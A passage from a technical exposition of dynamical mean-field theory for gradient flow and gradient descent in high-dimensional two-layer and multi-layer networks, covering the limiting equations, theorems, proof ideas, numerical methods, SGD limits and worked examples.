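\frac{d\theta^t}{dt} &= u^t - \int_0^t R_\ell(t,s)\,\theta^s\,ds - (\Lambda^t+\Gamma^t)\,\theta^t,\\
r^t &= w^t - \frac1\delta\int_0^t R_\theta(t,s)\,\ell_s(r^s;z)\,ds .
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $u$ and $w$ are independent Gaussian processes with mean zero, meaning random functions whose values at any finite set of times are jointly Gaussian. Their covariances are $C_\ell(t,s)/\delta$ and $C_\theta(t,s)$. The remaining objects are deterministic:

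$$
\begin{aligned}
&C_\theta(t,s)=\mathbb E[\theta^t(\theta^s)^{\mathsf T}], && C_\ell(t,s)=\mathbb E[\ell_t(r^t;z)\,\ell_s(r^s;z)^{\mathsf T}],\\
&R_\theta(t,s)=\mathbb E\big[\partial\theta^t/\partial u^s\big], && R_\ell(t,s)=\mathbb E\big[\partial\ell_t(r^t;z)/\partial w^s\big],\qquad \Gamma^t=\mathbb E[\nabla_r\ell_t(r^t;z)].
\end{aligned}
$$

As in discrete time, $w^t$ is the preactivation of a left-out sample and $u^t$ is the sampling noise in the gradient. The matrix $\Gamma^t$ is the average curvature of the loss and controls the drift that would remain with unlimited data.

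The response function $R_\theta(t,s)$ measures how far a small push to a weight at time $s$ has moved that weight by time $t$. A training sample pushes the weights at every moment, and the integral in the second equation sums the remaining effect of those pushes on the sample's own preactivation. For a sample, $R_\ell(t,s)$ measures how much a change in $w^s$ alters the loss derivative at the later time $t$. In the discrete recursion, $\Gamma^t$ corresponds to the term with $s=t$ in the sum of average derivatives, and $R_\ell$ to the terms with $s<t$, divided by $\eta$.

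Differentiating the two equations for $\theta^t$ and $r^t$ gives equations for the responses:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\frac{d}{dt}R_\theta(t,s) &= -(\Lambda^t+\Gamma^t)R_\theta(t,s)-\int_s^t R_\ell(t,v)R_\theta(v,s)\,dv,\qquad R_\theta(s,s)=I,\\
\frac{\partial\ell_t}{\partial w^s} &= -\frac1\delta\nabla_r\ell_t\left[R_\theta(t,s)\nabla_r\ell_s+\int_s^tR_\theta(t,v)\frac{\partial\ell_v}{\partial w^s}\,dv\right].
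\end{aligned}
$$

The derivative on the sample side is random because it depends on the path of $r$, so $R_\ell$ is its average. Celentano and colleagues take these equations as definitions, so they don't have to prove that the solutions are derivatives in the strict sense.

The system is self-consistent. The distribution of $\theta$ determines $C_\theta$ and $R_\theta$, which determine the distribution of $r$. That distribution determines $C_\ell$, $R_\ell$ and $\Gamma$, which determine the distribution of $\theta$. Because each quantity depends only on the past, one can solve this circular system forward in time.

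The original flow has no memory, since $X$ and the current weights determine its whole future. Memory appears in the limit because $\theta^t$ tracks the weights on one feature and averages over the rest of the system, whose current state still depends on the earlier values of those weights.

### A single neuron

The flow above contains no labels, only the noise $z$. To include labels, which depend on $X\theta_*$, one appends $\theta_*$ to the weights as an extra column that never moves. In the limit, this adds one term to the equation for $\theta^t$. For a single neuron with $a_1=1$, squared loss, no weight decay and label $y=\varphi(w^*)+\varepsilon$, let $D^t=(\sigma(r^t)-y)\,\sigma'(r^t)$. Then

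$$
\begin{aligned}
\frac{d\theta^t}{dt} &= -\Gamma^t\theta^t-\int_0^tR_\ell(t,s)\,\theta^s\,ds-R_\ell(t,*)\,\Theta_*+u^t,\\
r^t &= w^t-\frac1\delta\int_0^tR_\theta(t,s)\,D^s\,ds,
\end{aligned}
$$

with

$$
\Gamma^t=\mathbb E\big[\sigma'(r^t)^2+(\sigma(r^t)-y)\,\sigma''(r^t)\big],\qquad R_\ell(t,*)=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial D^t}{\partial w^*}\right].
$$

The term with $\Theta_*$ carries the signal. When $R_\ell(t,*)$ is negative, it pulls each weight toward the corresponding coordinate of the hidden direction. (The paper's own single-neuron example has $y-\sigma(r)$ in place of $\sigma(r)-y$, which is inconsistent with its definition of the loss.)

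For noiseless linear regression, the system has an exact solution. The response $R_\theta(t,s)$ is the average of $e^{-\lambda(t-s)}$ over the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $X^{\mathsf T}X/\delta$. If training starts from zero and the hidden coordinates have mean square 1, the test error is the average of $e^{-2\lambda t}$, which equals 0.268 at $\delta=2$ and $t=1$. Gradient descent with step size $\eta=0.5$ reaches $t=1$ in two steps, with a test error of 0.227. The error is 0.246 after four steps of size 0.25 and 0.259 after ten steps of size 0.1. The gap between gradient descent and gradient flow shrinks roughly in proportion to $\eta$.

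### What the theorems state

The existence theorem assumes that $\ell_t(r;z)$ and its derivatives in $r$ and $t$ are Lipschitz in $r$ and $t$, with constants that do not depend on $z$. It also assumes that $\Lambda^t$ is bounded and Lipschitz, and that $\theta^0$ and $\ell_t(0;z)$ have finite second moments. Under these conditions, the DMFT system has exactly one solution with $C_\theta$ and $R_\theta$ bounded on bounded time intervals. Its covariances and responses grow at most exponentially in time.

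For the convergence theorem, the entries of $\sqrt d\,X$ are independent draws from one sub-Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The starting weights and $z$ are independent of $X$, and their histograms and second moments converge. Fix a time horizon $T$. Then, for every bounded continuous function $\psi$ of a whole trajectory,

$$
\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d\psi\big(W_i^{[0,T]}\big)\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbb E\,\psi\big(\theta^{[0,T]}\big)\qquad\text{in probability},
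$$

where $W_i^{[0,T]}$ is the path of row $i$ from time 0 to $T$. For example, $\psi$ may be the largest absolute value a weight reaches, capped at some bound. The same holds on the sample side for the paths of the preactivations together with $z$.

The theorem gives no convergence rate, so it does not determine how large $d$ must be for a given accuracy. The time horizon $T$ stays fixed while $n$ and $d$ grow. Gradient descent has the same limit as the flow if its step size goes to zero as $d$ grows, while a fixed step size leads to the discrete-time recursion.

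The squared error is unbounded, so results for bounded test functions do not cover it. For Gaussian entries, Celentano and colleagues also allow functions of quadratic growth at finitely many times. *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* (Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2026) extends this to sub-Gaussian entries, which need not be identically distributed, but requires one more Lipschitz derivative of $\ell_t$ and convergence of all moments of the starting weights and $z$.

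The two-layer network with squared loss is the running example of Celentano and colleagues, but it fails their Lipschitz condition when the labels are unbounded. Differentiating $D_j$ with respect to $r_j$ gives

$$
\frac{\partial D_j}{\partial r_j}=a_j^2\,\sigma'(r_j)^2+\Big(\sum_ka_k\sigma(r_k)-y\Big)a_j\,\sigma''(r_j).
$$

This contains $y\,\sigma''(r_j)$, so with a curved activation no single constant works for all labels. Gaussian label noise violates the condition, and so does an unbounded link function even without noise. The condition holds for the hyperbolic tangent activation with bounded noise and a smooth, bounded link function. It also holds under Gaussian noise for a smooth loss with bounded slope, such as a smoothed Huber loss, if the activation and the link have bounded derivatives. Linear regression satisfies it because $\sigma''=0$. The theorem as stated does not cover cases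 where the condition fails, but this limitation is probably technical, since very large labels are rare and one could try to truncate them.

### The proof

The first step is to replace the flow with gradient descent with a small step size $\eta$. The largest singular value of $X$ stays close to $1+\sqrt\delta$, so the right-hand side of the flow is Lipschitz with a constant that does not grow with $d$. The distance between the two paths divided by $\sqrt d$ therefore goes to zero as $\eta \to 0$, uniformly over $[0,T]$ and over large $d$.

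At fixed $\eta$, the discretized flow is a GFOM with finitely many steps, so the change of variables to AMP applies. State evolution for AMP then gives a discrete version of the DMFT system. Celentano and colleagues use an AMP theorem of Chen and Lam that holds for sub-Gaussian matrices, so the limit is universal.

The last step is to let $\eta$ go to zero in the discrete system. As $\eta$ shrinks, the number of steps grows, and small errors in the covariances and responses could compound through the memory terms. To rule this out, the proof defines a map on triples $(C_\ell,R_\ell,\Gamma)$. The map takes a triple, solves the equation for $\theta$, and computes $C_\theta$ and $R_\theta$. It then uses these to solve the equation for $r$ and computes a new triple from the distribution of $r$. A solution of the DMFT system is a fixed point of this map.

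The map is a contraction under a distance weighted by $e^{-\lambda t}$, for a large constant $\lambda$. Integrating an error of size $e^{\lambda s}$ from 0 to $t$ gives at most $e^{\lambda t}/\lambda$. Computing $\theta$ involves such an integration, so this half of the map multiplies distances by a factor that goes to zero as $\lambda$ grows. The half that computes $r$ may increase distances, but by a factor that does not depend on $\lambda$. For $\lambda$ large enough, the full map therefore at least halves every distance, and Banach's fixed-point theorem gives existence and uniqueness.

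Because the map is a contraction, any triple that it moves by at most $\epsilon$ lies within $2\epsilon$ of the fixed point. The discrete solution satisfies the continuous equations up to an error that vanishes as $\eta \to 0$, so it converges to their solution. Together, the three steps prove convergence at any finite set of times. A bound on how fast typical paths can vary extends this result to whole trajectories.

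### Solving the equations on a computer

Nishiyama and Imaizumi divide time into steps of 0.05 and start from a guess for $C_\theta$ and $R_\theta$. They draw 8,000 sample paths of $r$ and average over them to estimate $C_\ell$, $R_\ell$ and $\Gamma$. They use these estimates to draw 8,000 paths of $\theta$ and compute new values of $C_\theta$ and $R_\theta$. The next guess is 0.8 times the new values plus 0.2 times the old ones. About ten rounds were enough in their examples.

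The computation and memory required do not depend on $n$ or $d$, but they rise quickly with the number of time steps $K$. Storing the covariances and responses for every pair of times takes memory proportional to $K^2$. Computing the random derivative $\partial\ell_t/\partial w^s$ takes the most work. For each sample path and pair of times, its equation contains a sum over all the times in between, so the work per path grows as $K^3$, and halving the time step or doubling the horizon multiplies it by eight.

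For a single neuron run to time 20 in steps of 0.05, $K=400$ and each round takes about 85 billion multiplications. Simulating gradient descent directly with $d=1024$ and $n=2048$ takes about 1.7 billion for the same 400 steps. Solving the equations this way is therefore slower than running the algorithm at moderate dimensions. The equations are more useful for exact limits and for analysis on paper. Such analysis can cover networks whose width also grows, and learning at times of order $\log d$.

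Stein's lemma avoids the random derivatives by recovering $R_\ell$ from average products of $\ell_t$ with the noise $w^s$. The work per path then grows only as $K^2$, plus a single linear system that takes on the order of $K^3$ operations to solve. However, $w$ changes little over a short time step, so its covariance matrix is nearly singular and magnifies sampling errors. Nishiyama and Imaizumi use the lemma only for $R_\ell(t,*)$ in logistic regression, where the labels are signs and have no derivative.

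### Other routes to the same equations

The equations come from the theory of spin glasses, a family of magnet models that includes the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model. Sompolinsky and Zippelius derived the first versions in 1981 and 1982, and in 1993 Cugliandolo and Kurchan used a related system to study magnets that never settle into equilibrium. Ben Arous and Guionnet gave the first proofs in the 1990s by estimating the probabilities of entire paths. Their approach requires random noise in the dynamics, so it does not apply to gradient flow, which is deterministic once the data are fixed.

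Dandi and colleagues prove the DMFT limit without using AMP. They first replace the functions in the algorithm with smooth ones, then show that the joint distribution of one coordinate's iterates converges to the DMFT process and that any two coordinates become uncorrelated as the dimension grows. The average over many nearly uncorrelated coordinates has a small variance, so it converges to the same limit. The proof allows nonlinear functions on both the feature and sample sides, and it does not need the Lipschitz derivatives that Celentano and colleagues require. But it works in discrete time, so reaching gradient flow would still require letting the step size go to zero. The functions themselves must also be Lipschitz jointly in the preactivations and the label noise, so the theorem does not cover squared loss with a curved activation and unbounded labels.

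### Stochastic gradient descent

When each batch contains a fixed fraction of the dataset, stochastic gradient descent has a discrete-time limit. Physicists led by Mignacco derived it, and Gerbelot and co-authors proved it in 2024. In their equations, a random variable equal to 0 or 1 indicates at each step whether the typical sample belongs to the batch.

Practical batches are usually a much smaller part of the data. For a batch of $B$ samples with $B$ much smaller than $n$, Nishiyama and Imaizumi replace the algorithm by a stochastic gradient flow, which adds random noise with the same covariance as the batch noise. Its strength depends on the temperature $\tau=\eta d/B$. In the limit, the typical preactivation becomes

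$$
r^t=w^t-\frac1\delta\int_0^tR_\theta(t,s)\,\ell_s(r^s;z)\,\big(ds+\sqrt{\tau\delta}\,dB^s\big),
$$

where $B^s$ is a Brownian motion, the continuous-time limit of a random walk. The noise $u$ gains a corresponding random part. The existence proof works only up to some finite time $T_*$, unless $\tau=0$ or $\ell_t$ is linear in $r$. Their rough lower bound on $T_*$ is proportional to $\delta^2/(\tau^2q^2)$, so it shrinks for hotter or wider networks. They expect the solution to exist for all times, because the flow itself does not blow up.

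For linear regression, the system reduces to two equations for the training and test errors:

$$
\begin{aligned}
E_{\rm train}(t)&=E^0_{\rm train}(t)+\tau\int_0^tH_2(t-s)\,E_{\rm train}(s)\,ds,\\
E_{\rm test}(t)&=E^0_{\rm test}(t)+\tau\int_0^tH_1(t-s)\,E_{\rm train}(s)\,ds .
\end{aligned}
$$

The errors with superscript 0 are those of noiseless gradient flow, and $H_i(t)$ is the average of $\lambda^ie^{-2\lambda t}$ over the eigenvalues. At each moment, batch noise adds error that is proportional to the current training error and later decays. The integral of $H_2$ over all times is $1/2$, so the training error stays bounded for $\tau<2$ and grows exponentially for $\tau>2$. Paquette and co-authors had earlier derived equivalent equations using random matrix theory.

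Nishiyama and Imaizumi tested logistic regression by running stochastic gradient descent with batches of 10 on 2,048 samples with 1,024 features. The training and test errors, averaged over ten runs, agreed well with the DMFT curves at several temperatures. The theorem does not formally cover this case because the labels are signs.

Fan and Wang study stochastic gradient descent directly, without approximating it by a flow. They let the batch size grow more slowly than $n$ and measure time in epochs, where one epoch uses each sample once on average. A typical sample then enters only a few batches per epoch, at random times that form a Poisson process in the limit. Its preactivation jumps at those times, whereas under stochastic gradient flow, which is driven by Brownian motion, it moves continuously. The two processes have the same mean and variance, which is enough to give the same training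 and test errors in linear regression. For other losses the limits differ, so stochastic gradient flow is only an approximation unless the learning rate is small.

The difference can persist to the end of training. In Fan and Wang's simulations on non-convex losses, stochastic gradient descent reached minima with a different test error from those reached by either flow, and the DMFT equations predicted this difference. The Poisson version is also faster to solve numerically because integrals over time become sums over a few jumps.

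### Long times and diagonal linear networks

One can sometimes find the limit of the DMFT system as $t\to\infty$ without computing the whole trajectory. Celentano and colleagues show that if the solution converges exponentially fast, its limit satisfies a finite set of equations for a few matrices. Exponential convergence holds for convex losses with weight decay, and for strongly convex losses without it when $\delta>1$. In both cases, the limiting weights have the same distribution as those of the minimizer of the training loss. For linear regression, a heuristic calculation gives a distance to the minimizer that decays like $e^{-\lambda_{\min}t}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $X^{\mathsf T}X/\delta$, about 0.086 at $\delta=2$. For non-convex losses, the conditions for exponential convergence are an open problem.

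Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2025), in *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, carried out a long-time analysis for a simple non-convex model. A diagonal linear network predicts $\langle x,\theta\rangle$, but writes each weight as $\theta_i=\frac12(g_i^2-h_i^2)$ and trains $g$ and $h$. All these parameters start at the same value $\alpha>0$. The labels follow a noisy linear model, and the loss may include an $\ell_2$ penalty of strength $\rho$ on $g$ and $h$. In the limit, a typical weight satisfies

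$$
\frac{d\theta^t}{dt}=-\sqrt{(\theta^t)^2+\alpha^4e^{-2\rho t}}\;G^t-\rho\,\theta^t,
$$

where $G^t$ is an effective gradient that contains Gaussian noise and memory. With unlimited data, $G^t$ is simply $\theta^t-\Theta_*$. The square root makes the equation nonlinear in the weight, so the weights are no longer Gaussian given the signal, as they are for a two-layer network.

If $\alpha$ is large, the square root is nearly constant at first and the network behaves like ordinary linear regression. It fits the data within a time of order $\alpha^{-2}$. With a penalty, the linear approximation breaks down near time $2\log(\alpha)/\rho$, and the weights then move quickly to a sparse solution. When $\delta<1$ and the target is sparse, the test error therefore drops suddenly, long after the network has fitted the training data. This effect is known as grokking.

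If $\alpha$ is small, the loss barely changes at first. With unlimited data, a coordinate with $|\Theta_*|>\rho$ starts to grow visibly at about time $2\log(1/\alpha)/(|\Theta_*|-\rho)$, and the other coordinates stay near zero. Coordinates with larger $|\Theta_*|$ therefore appear first. Without a penalty ($\rho=0$), a coordinate with $|\Theta_*|=1$ takes half as long to appear as one with $|\Theta_*|=1/2$.

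The final solution depends on $\rho$, $\delta$ and sometimes $\alpha$. With a penalty, training converges to linear regression with an $\ell_1$ penalty, and without one it converges to ordinary least squares if $\delta>1$. When $\delta<1$ and there is no penalty, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and gradient flow selects the one that minimizes

$$
\alpha^2\sum_iJ(\theta_i/\alpha^2),\qquad J(x)=x\sinh^{-1}(x)-\sqrt{1+x^2}+1 .
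$$

This behaves like the squared $\ell_2$ norm for large $\alpha$ and like the $\ell_1$ norm for small $\alpha$. Woodworth and co-authors proved this selection rule for arbitrary data in 2020. The DMFT analysis adds exact predictions of the test error and the speed of convergence. The loss decays exponentially, at a rate that increases with $\alpha$. A small starting value therefore gives a better solution for sparse targets but takes longer to reach it. With a penalty, convergence is slower than exponential, because coordinates close to the threshold between growing and vanishing can take arbitrarily long to settle.

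Nishiyama and Imaizumi derive these timescales, limits and rates heuristically. They prove the DMFT equations only up to a fixed time, and for a modified network in which a smooth cutoff limits very large parameters. In simulations with 500 features, the final errors and convergence rates agreed closely with the predictions. On gene-expression data with 100 samples and 200 features, the final errors still matched. The convergence rates differed from the predicted values but increased with $\alpha$, as predicted.

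## Multi-layer networks with every layer trained

In the two-layer network considered so far, gradient descent changed only the first-layer weights. Ordinary training updates all the layers at once, which takes the algorithm outside the class of general first-order methods. Han and Imaizumi found a way around this and proved a state evolution for networks with any fixed number of layers $L$ and any fixed width $q$. Their network is

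$$
f_W(x) = W_L^{\mathsf T}\,\sigma\big(W_{L-1}^{\mathsf T}\cdots\sigma(W_1^{\mathsf T}x)\big).
$$

The first-layer matrix $W_1$ is $d\times q$, the middle matrices are $q\times q$, and $W_L$ is a single column. Layers of different widths can be padded with zeros to fit this form. The case $L=2$ is the earlier network, with $W_2$ holding the output weights $a_1,\dots,a_q$. The labels again follow a single-index model.

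### The gradient in each layer

Take one sample with preactivations $r\in\mathbb R^q$ and label $y$. The forward pass computes

$$
h_1=r,\qquad h_\alpha=W_\alpha^{\mathsf T}\sigma(h_{\alpha-1})\quad\text{for }\alpha=2,\dots,L,
$$

and $h_L$ is the network's output. Backpropagation works from the last layer to the first and computes the derivative $D_\alpha$ of the sample's loss $\frac12(h_L-y)^2$ with respect to $h_\alpha$:

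$$
D_L=h_L-y,\qquad D_\alpha=\sigma'(h_\alpha)\odot\big(W_{\alpha+1}D_{\alpha+1}\big),
$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. For $L=2$, $D_1$ is the vector of derivatives $D$ from the earlier sections. One step of gradient descent is then

$$
\begin{aligned}
W_1^{t+1}&=W_1^t-\frac{\eta}{\delta}\,X^{\mathsf T}D_1\big(XW_1^t;\,y,\,W_2^t,\dots,W_L^t\big),\\
W_\alpha^{t+1}&=W_\alpha^t-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma\big(h_{\alpha-1,i}^t\big)\big(D_{\alpha,i}^t\big)^{\mathsf T}\qquad(\alpha\ge2).
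\end{aligned}
$$

The first line has the familiar shape, $X^{\mathsf T}$ times a function that acts on one sample at a time. The second line contains no multiplication by $X^{\mathsf T}$ at all. It averages a $q\times q$ matrix over the samples. (Only the first-layer step needs the factor $d$ from before. Han and Imaizumi also let the step size differ between layers and steps.)

From the second step on, this average breaks row-separability, as it does when one trains the output weights of a two-layer network. The derivative $D_1$ for sample $i$ then uses $W_2^1,\dots,W_L^1$, which depend on every row of $XW_1^0$. The existing state evolution for non-separable functions would not be enough, since it assumes a Gaussian matrix and Han and Imaizumi want a result that also covers other distributions.

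Yet the dependence is weak, because each sample contributes a term of size $1/n$ to the deeper weights and affects the other samples only through the sum of these terms.

### Substituting deterministic weights

The gradient fluctuates much more for first-layer weights than for deeper ones. For a first-layer weight on feature $j$, the gradient step sums $n$ terms $X_{ij}D_{1,i}$, each with random sign and size about $1/\sqrt d$, so the sum fluctuates by about $\sqrt{\delta}$ and remains random however large $d$ is. For a deeper weight, the step is an average of $n$ terms of order one, which fluctuates by only about $1/\sqrt n$. There are also few deeper weights. With $d=600$, $q=10$ and three layers, the first layer has 6,000 weights and the other two have 110 in total.

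One would therefore expect each deeper matrix $W_\alpha^t$ to settle on a deterministic matrix $V_\alpha^t$ as $n$ and $d$ grow. If these limits were known in advance, one could put them in place of the real deeper weights, and the algorithm

$$
\tilde W_1^{t+1}=\tilde W_1^t-\frac{\eta}{\delta}\,X^{\mathsf T}D_1\big(X\tilde W_1^t;\,y,\,V_2^t,\dots,V_L^t\big),\qquad \tilde W_1^0=W_1^0,
$$

would be a GFOM, because $D_1$ with fixed deeper weights is row-separable.

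The $V_\alpha^t$ are not known in advance, since $V_\alpha^{t+1}$ depends on the distribution of the preactivations after $t$ steps, which depends on the earlier $V$'s. But they can be computed one step at a time. The initial weights give $V_\alpha^0=W_\alpha^0$. State evolution for the preactivations at step 0 gives the expected gradient of each deeper layer, which determines $V_\alpha^1$. That fixes the function $D_1$ for the next step of the auxiliary algorithm. State evolution then describes the next preactivations, and the process repeats. Han and Imaizumi call this an iterative reduction scheme.

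The rest of the proof shows, by induction on the steps, that the auxiliary iterates stay close to those of real gradient descent. Suppose the two runs are close after $t$ steps. Multiplying by $X$ keeps the first-layer iterates close, since the largest singular value of $X$ is bounded. For the deeper layers, the proof compares a sample average along the real run with an expectation, and the difference splits into two parts. The first is the error from replacing the real preactivations with the auxiliary ones, which the induction hypothesis controls. The second is the difference between an average over auxiliary preactivations and its expectation, which goes to zero by state evolution. Each step thus multiplies the accumulated error by at most a power of $\log d$ (times constants) and adds an error that is a negative power of $d$. Since the error starts at zero, it is a negative power of $d$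 after any fixed number of steps.

Curved activations and unbounded labels also complicate the proof, because together they violate the Lipschitz condition in the gradient-flow theorem of Celentano and colleagues. Han and Imaizumi cap $D_1$ smoothly at a level that grows like a power of $\log d$. They show that the preactivations and weights of the auxiliary run are delocalized, meaning that with probability at least $1 - d^{-100}$, no entry exceeds a power of $\log d$. The cap therefore almost never takes effect, and the capped algorithm satisfies the conditions of Han's earlier theorem on first-order methods. Gaussian label noise is allowed because the largest of $n$ such values grows only like $\sqrt{\log n}$. The errors must decay like a power of $d$, because slower decay might not outweigh the logarithms.

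### One cycle of the recursion

Han and Imaizumi divide each cycle into five steps, S1 to S5. As before, $w^t\in\mathbb R^q$ is the Gaussian preactivation of a left-out sample, $w^*$ is its projection on $\theta_*$, and $u^t$ is the sampling noise in the first-layer gradient. After $t$ steps, the limiting description of the first-layer weights on feature $j$ is

$$
\Theta_j^t=m_j^t-\eta\sum_{s<t}\rho_{ts}\,u^s .
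$$

The vector $m_j^t$ is deterministic and depends on that feature's actual initial weights and on $\theta_{*,j}$. The $q\times q$ matrix $\rho_{ts}$ gives the share of a push received in step $s$ that remains after $t$ steps. Suppose $m^t$, the matrices $\rho_{ts}$ and the deeper weights $V^t$ are known.

S1 describes the preactivations of a training sample,

$$
R^t=w^t-\frac{\eta}{\delta}\sum_{s<t}\rho_{ts}\,D_1^s .
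$$

The sum is the memory term. In each earlier step $s$, the sample moved the first-layer weights along its own derivative $D_1^s=D_1(R^s;y,V^s)$, and $\rho_{ts}$ measures how much that movement still affects the sample.

S2 fixes the distribution of the Gaussian part. The covariance of $w^t$ and $w^s$ is the average over features of the product of the weights at the two steps,

$$
\mathbb E[w^t(w^s)^{\mathsf T}]=\frac1d(m^t)^{\mathsf T}m^s+\Omega_{ts},\qquad
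\Omega_{ts}=\eta^2\sum_{a<t}\sum_{b<s}\rho_{ta}\,\mathbb E[u^a(u^b)^{\mathsf T}]\,\rho_{sb}^{\mathsf T},
$$

where $m^t$ is the $d\times q$ matrix with rows $m_j^t$ and $\Omega_{ts}$ collects the noise that has built up in the weights. The covariance with $w^*$ is $(m^t)^{\mathsf T}\theta_*/d$.

S3 measures how the new gradient responds to everything that went into it:

$$
\tau_{ts}=-\eta\,\mathbb E\Big[\frac{dD_1^t}{dw^s}\Big],\qquad
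g^t=-\eta\,\mathbb E\Big[\frac{dD_1^t}{dw^*}\Big],\qquad
\mathbb E[u^t(u^s)^{\mathsf T}]=\frac1\delta\,\mathbb E[D_1^t(D_1^s)^{\mathsf T}].
$$

The matrix $\tau_{ts}$ is the feedback from the weights at step $s$, and the vector $g^t$ is the pull toward the hidden direction. As before, these are total derivatives. They also update the response matrices, by $\rho_{t+1,t}=I$ and

$$
\rho_{t+1,s}=\rho_{ts}+\sum_{r=s+1}^{t}\tau_{tr}\,\rho_{rs}\qquad(s<t).
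$$

*Gradient descent inference in empirical risk minimization* (2024) uses the same two families of coefficients for gradient descent in simpler models such as linear and logistic regression. In those models $\tau_{ts}$ and $\rho_{ts}$ are scalars, but for a network with $q$ neurons they are matrices because each neuron's derivative depends on all the others.

S4 moves the deterministic part of the first layer,

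$$
m_j^{t+1}=m_j^t+\sum_{s\le t}\tau_{ts}\,m_j^s+\theta_{*,j}\,g^t ,
$$

and S5 moves the deeper layers along their expected gradients,

$$
V_\alpha^{t+1}=V_\alpha^t-\eta\,\mathbb E\big[\sigma(h_{\alpha-1}^t)\,(D_\alpha^t)^{\mathsf T}\big].
$$

The forward and backward passes in S5 use the weights $V^t$ and start from $R^t$ rather than $w^t$, because the network computes its gradient on samples it has already trained on. S5 is the only step without a counterpart in the two-layer recursion, and its output affects everything else through $D_1$.

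### Two steps by hand

As a test, we return to the earlier noiseless linear regression but change the predictor to $f(x)=a\langle w,x\rangle$, a two-layer linear network of width 1. Gradient descent trains both $w$ and $a$. Let $\delta=2$ and $\eta=0.5$, let $\theta_*$ have mean square 1, and start from $w=0$ and $a^0=1$. The derivatives are $D_2=ar-y$ and $D_1=a(ar-y)$, with $y=w^*$.

In the first cycle the output weight does not move, because its gradient is an average of $r\,(ar-y)$ and $r$ is still zero. The first layer therefore moves as it did before, to $m^1=0.5\,\theta_*$ plus noise, and $w^1$ has variance 0.375 and covariance 0.5 with $w^*$. Since $D_1^0=-w^*$, S1 gives in the second cycle

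$$
R^1=w^1-0.25\,D_1^0=w^1+0.25\,w^* ,
$$

and therefore $D_1^1=D_2^1=w^1-0.75\,w^*$. From these, $\tau_{11}=-0.5$ and $g^1=0.375$, so

$$
m^2=(1-0.5)\,m^1+0.375\,\theta_*=0.625\,\theta_* .
$$

This agrees with the earlier calculation, which also gave noise of variance 0.086, because $a$ has been 1 up to now. The new part is S5:

$$
a^2=1-0.5\;\mathbb E\big[R^1D_2^1\big]=1-0.5\,(-0.0625)=1.031 .
$$

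The eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $S=X^{\mathsf T}X/\delta$ give the same number. After one step $w=0.5\,S\theta_*$, so the gradient for $a$ is the average of $0.25\lambda^3-0.5\lambda^2$, which is $0.25(2.75)-0.5(1.5)=-0.0625$.

If we replaced $R^1$ with $w^1$ in S5, the expectation would be $-0.125$ and the output weight would reach 1.063. The memory term halves the change in the output weight because the first layer has already corrected part of the error on the training data, leaving less for the second layer to correct. The output weight is deterministic in the limit, but reusing the data still affects its value.

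### What the theorem states

Let $r_i^s$ be the preactivations of sample $i$ after $s$ steps, and let $R_i^s$ be the limiting variable computed with that sample's own label noise. For pseudo-Lipschitz test functions $\psi_i$ and $\phi_j$, which may vary from row to row, define the two differences

$$
\begin{aligned}
\Delta_{\rm samples}&=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\psi_i\big(\langle x_i,\theta_*\rangle,r_i^0,\dots,r_i^t\big)-\mathbb E\,\psi_i\big(w^*,R_i^0,\dots,R_i^t\big)\Big),\\
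\Delta_{\rm features}&=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^d\Big(\phi_j\big(W_{1,j}^0,\dots,W_{1,j}^t\big)-\mathbb E\,\phi_j\big(\Theta_j^0,\dots,\Theta_j^t\big)\Big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The main theorem of Han and Imaizumi bounds both of them together with the error in the deeper layers. For every fixed $t$ and every moment $p\ge1$,

$$
\mathbb E|\Delta_{\rm samples}|^p+\mathbb E|\Delta_{\rm features}|^p+\max_{\alpha\ge2,\;s\le t}\mathbb E\,\|W_\alpha^s-V_\alpha^s\|_\infty^p\;\le\;(K\Lambda\varkappa)^{c}\,d^{-1/c}.
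$$

The first-layer weights fluctuate like Gaussian variables around computable means, and every entry of every deeper matrix converges to a computable number. The expectations are over the data matrix alone, with the hidden direction, the initial weights and the label noise held fixed, so the prediction is for the particular initialization used, not for a typical one. $K$ bounds $\delta$, $1/\delta$ and the tails of the data, $\Lambda$ covers the step sizes and the smoothness of the functions involved, and $\varkappa$ grows with the largest entries of $\theta_*$, the initial weights and the noise.

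The exponent $c$ depends on $t$, $q$, $L$, $p$ and the growth of the link function, and the theorem gives no value for it. Han and Imaizumi say that one could track its value through the proof, but it would probably be far from the best possible. If $c$ were 10, increasing $d$ a thousandfold would only halve the factor $d^{-1/c}$. So the theorem establishes that the prediction error is polynomially small in $d$, but it doesn't give the size of the error at $d=1000$.

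The same theorem covers a corrected version of the preactivations. Adding the memory term back to the network's own preactivations, that is, computing

$$
XW_1^t+\frac{\eta}{\delta}\sum_{s<t}D_1^s\,\rho_{ts}^{\mathsf T}
$$

with one row per sample, gives rows that behave like the Gaussian $w^t$. This makes it possible to estimate the test error from the training data.

One can also read off how far the network travels. The squared distance between $W_1^t$ and $W_1^0$, divided by $d$, approaches

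$$
\frac1d\|m^t-W_1^0\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\Omega_{tt},
$$

which is generally of the same order as the size of the initial weights. The deeper layers likewise move by an amount of order one. In simulations with 300 samples, 600 features, sigmoid activations and width 10, Han and Imaizumi trained networks of two, three and five layers for 70 steps and saw clear movement in the first layer and the other shallow ones. In the five-layer network that movement looked small next to the last layer's, probably because the updates there were unstable.

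They consider the extensions to multi-index labels, noisy gradient descent, and stochastic gradient descent with batch sizes proportional to $n$ straightforward, but omit them to keep the notation manageable.

### Training error and test error

Write $f_V(r)$ for the output that the deeper layers, with weights $V$, compute from preactivations $r$. After $t$ steps the errors approach

$$
\text{training error}\to\mathbb E\big(f_{V^t}(R^t)-y\big)^2,\qquad
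\text{test error}\to\mathbb E\big(f_{V^t}(w^t)-y\big)^2,
$$

where $y=\varphi(w^*)+\varepsilon$ in both. The bound on the error has the same form as in the main theorem.

The two formulas have the same deeper weights, label and distribution of $w^t$. They differ only in the memory term $R^t-w^t$, which therefore causes the whole generalization gap, as it does when only the first layer is trained. Deeper layers can magnify or shrink the effect of this term but do not create an additional gap, because each of their weights is an average that a single sample barely changes.

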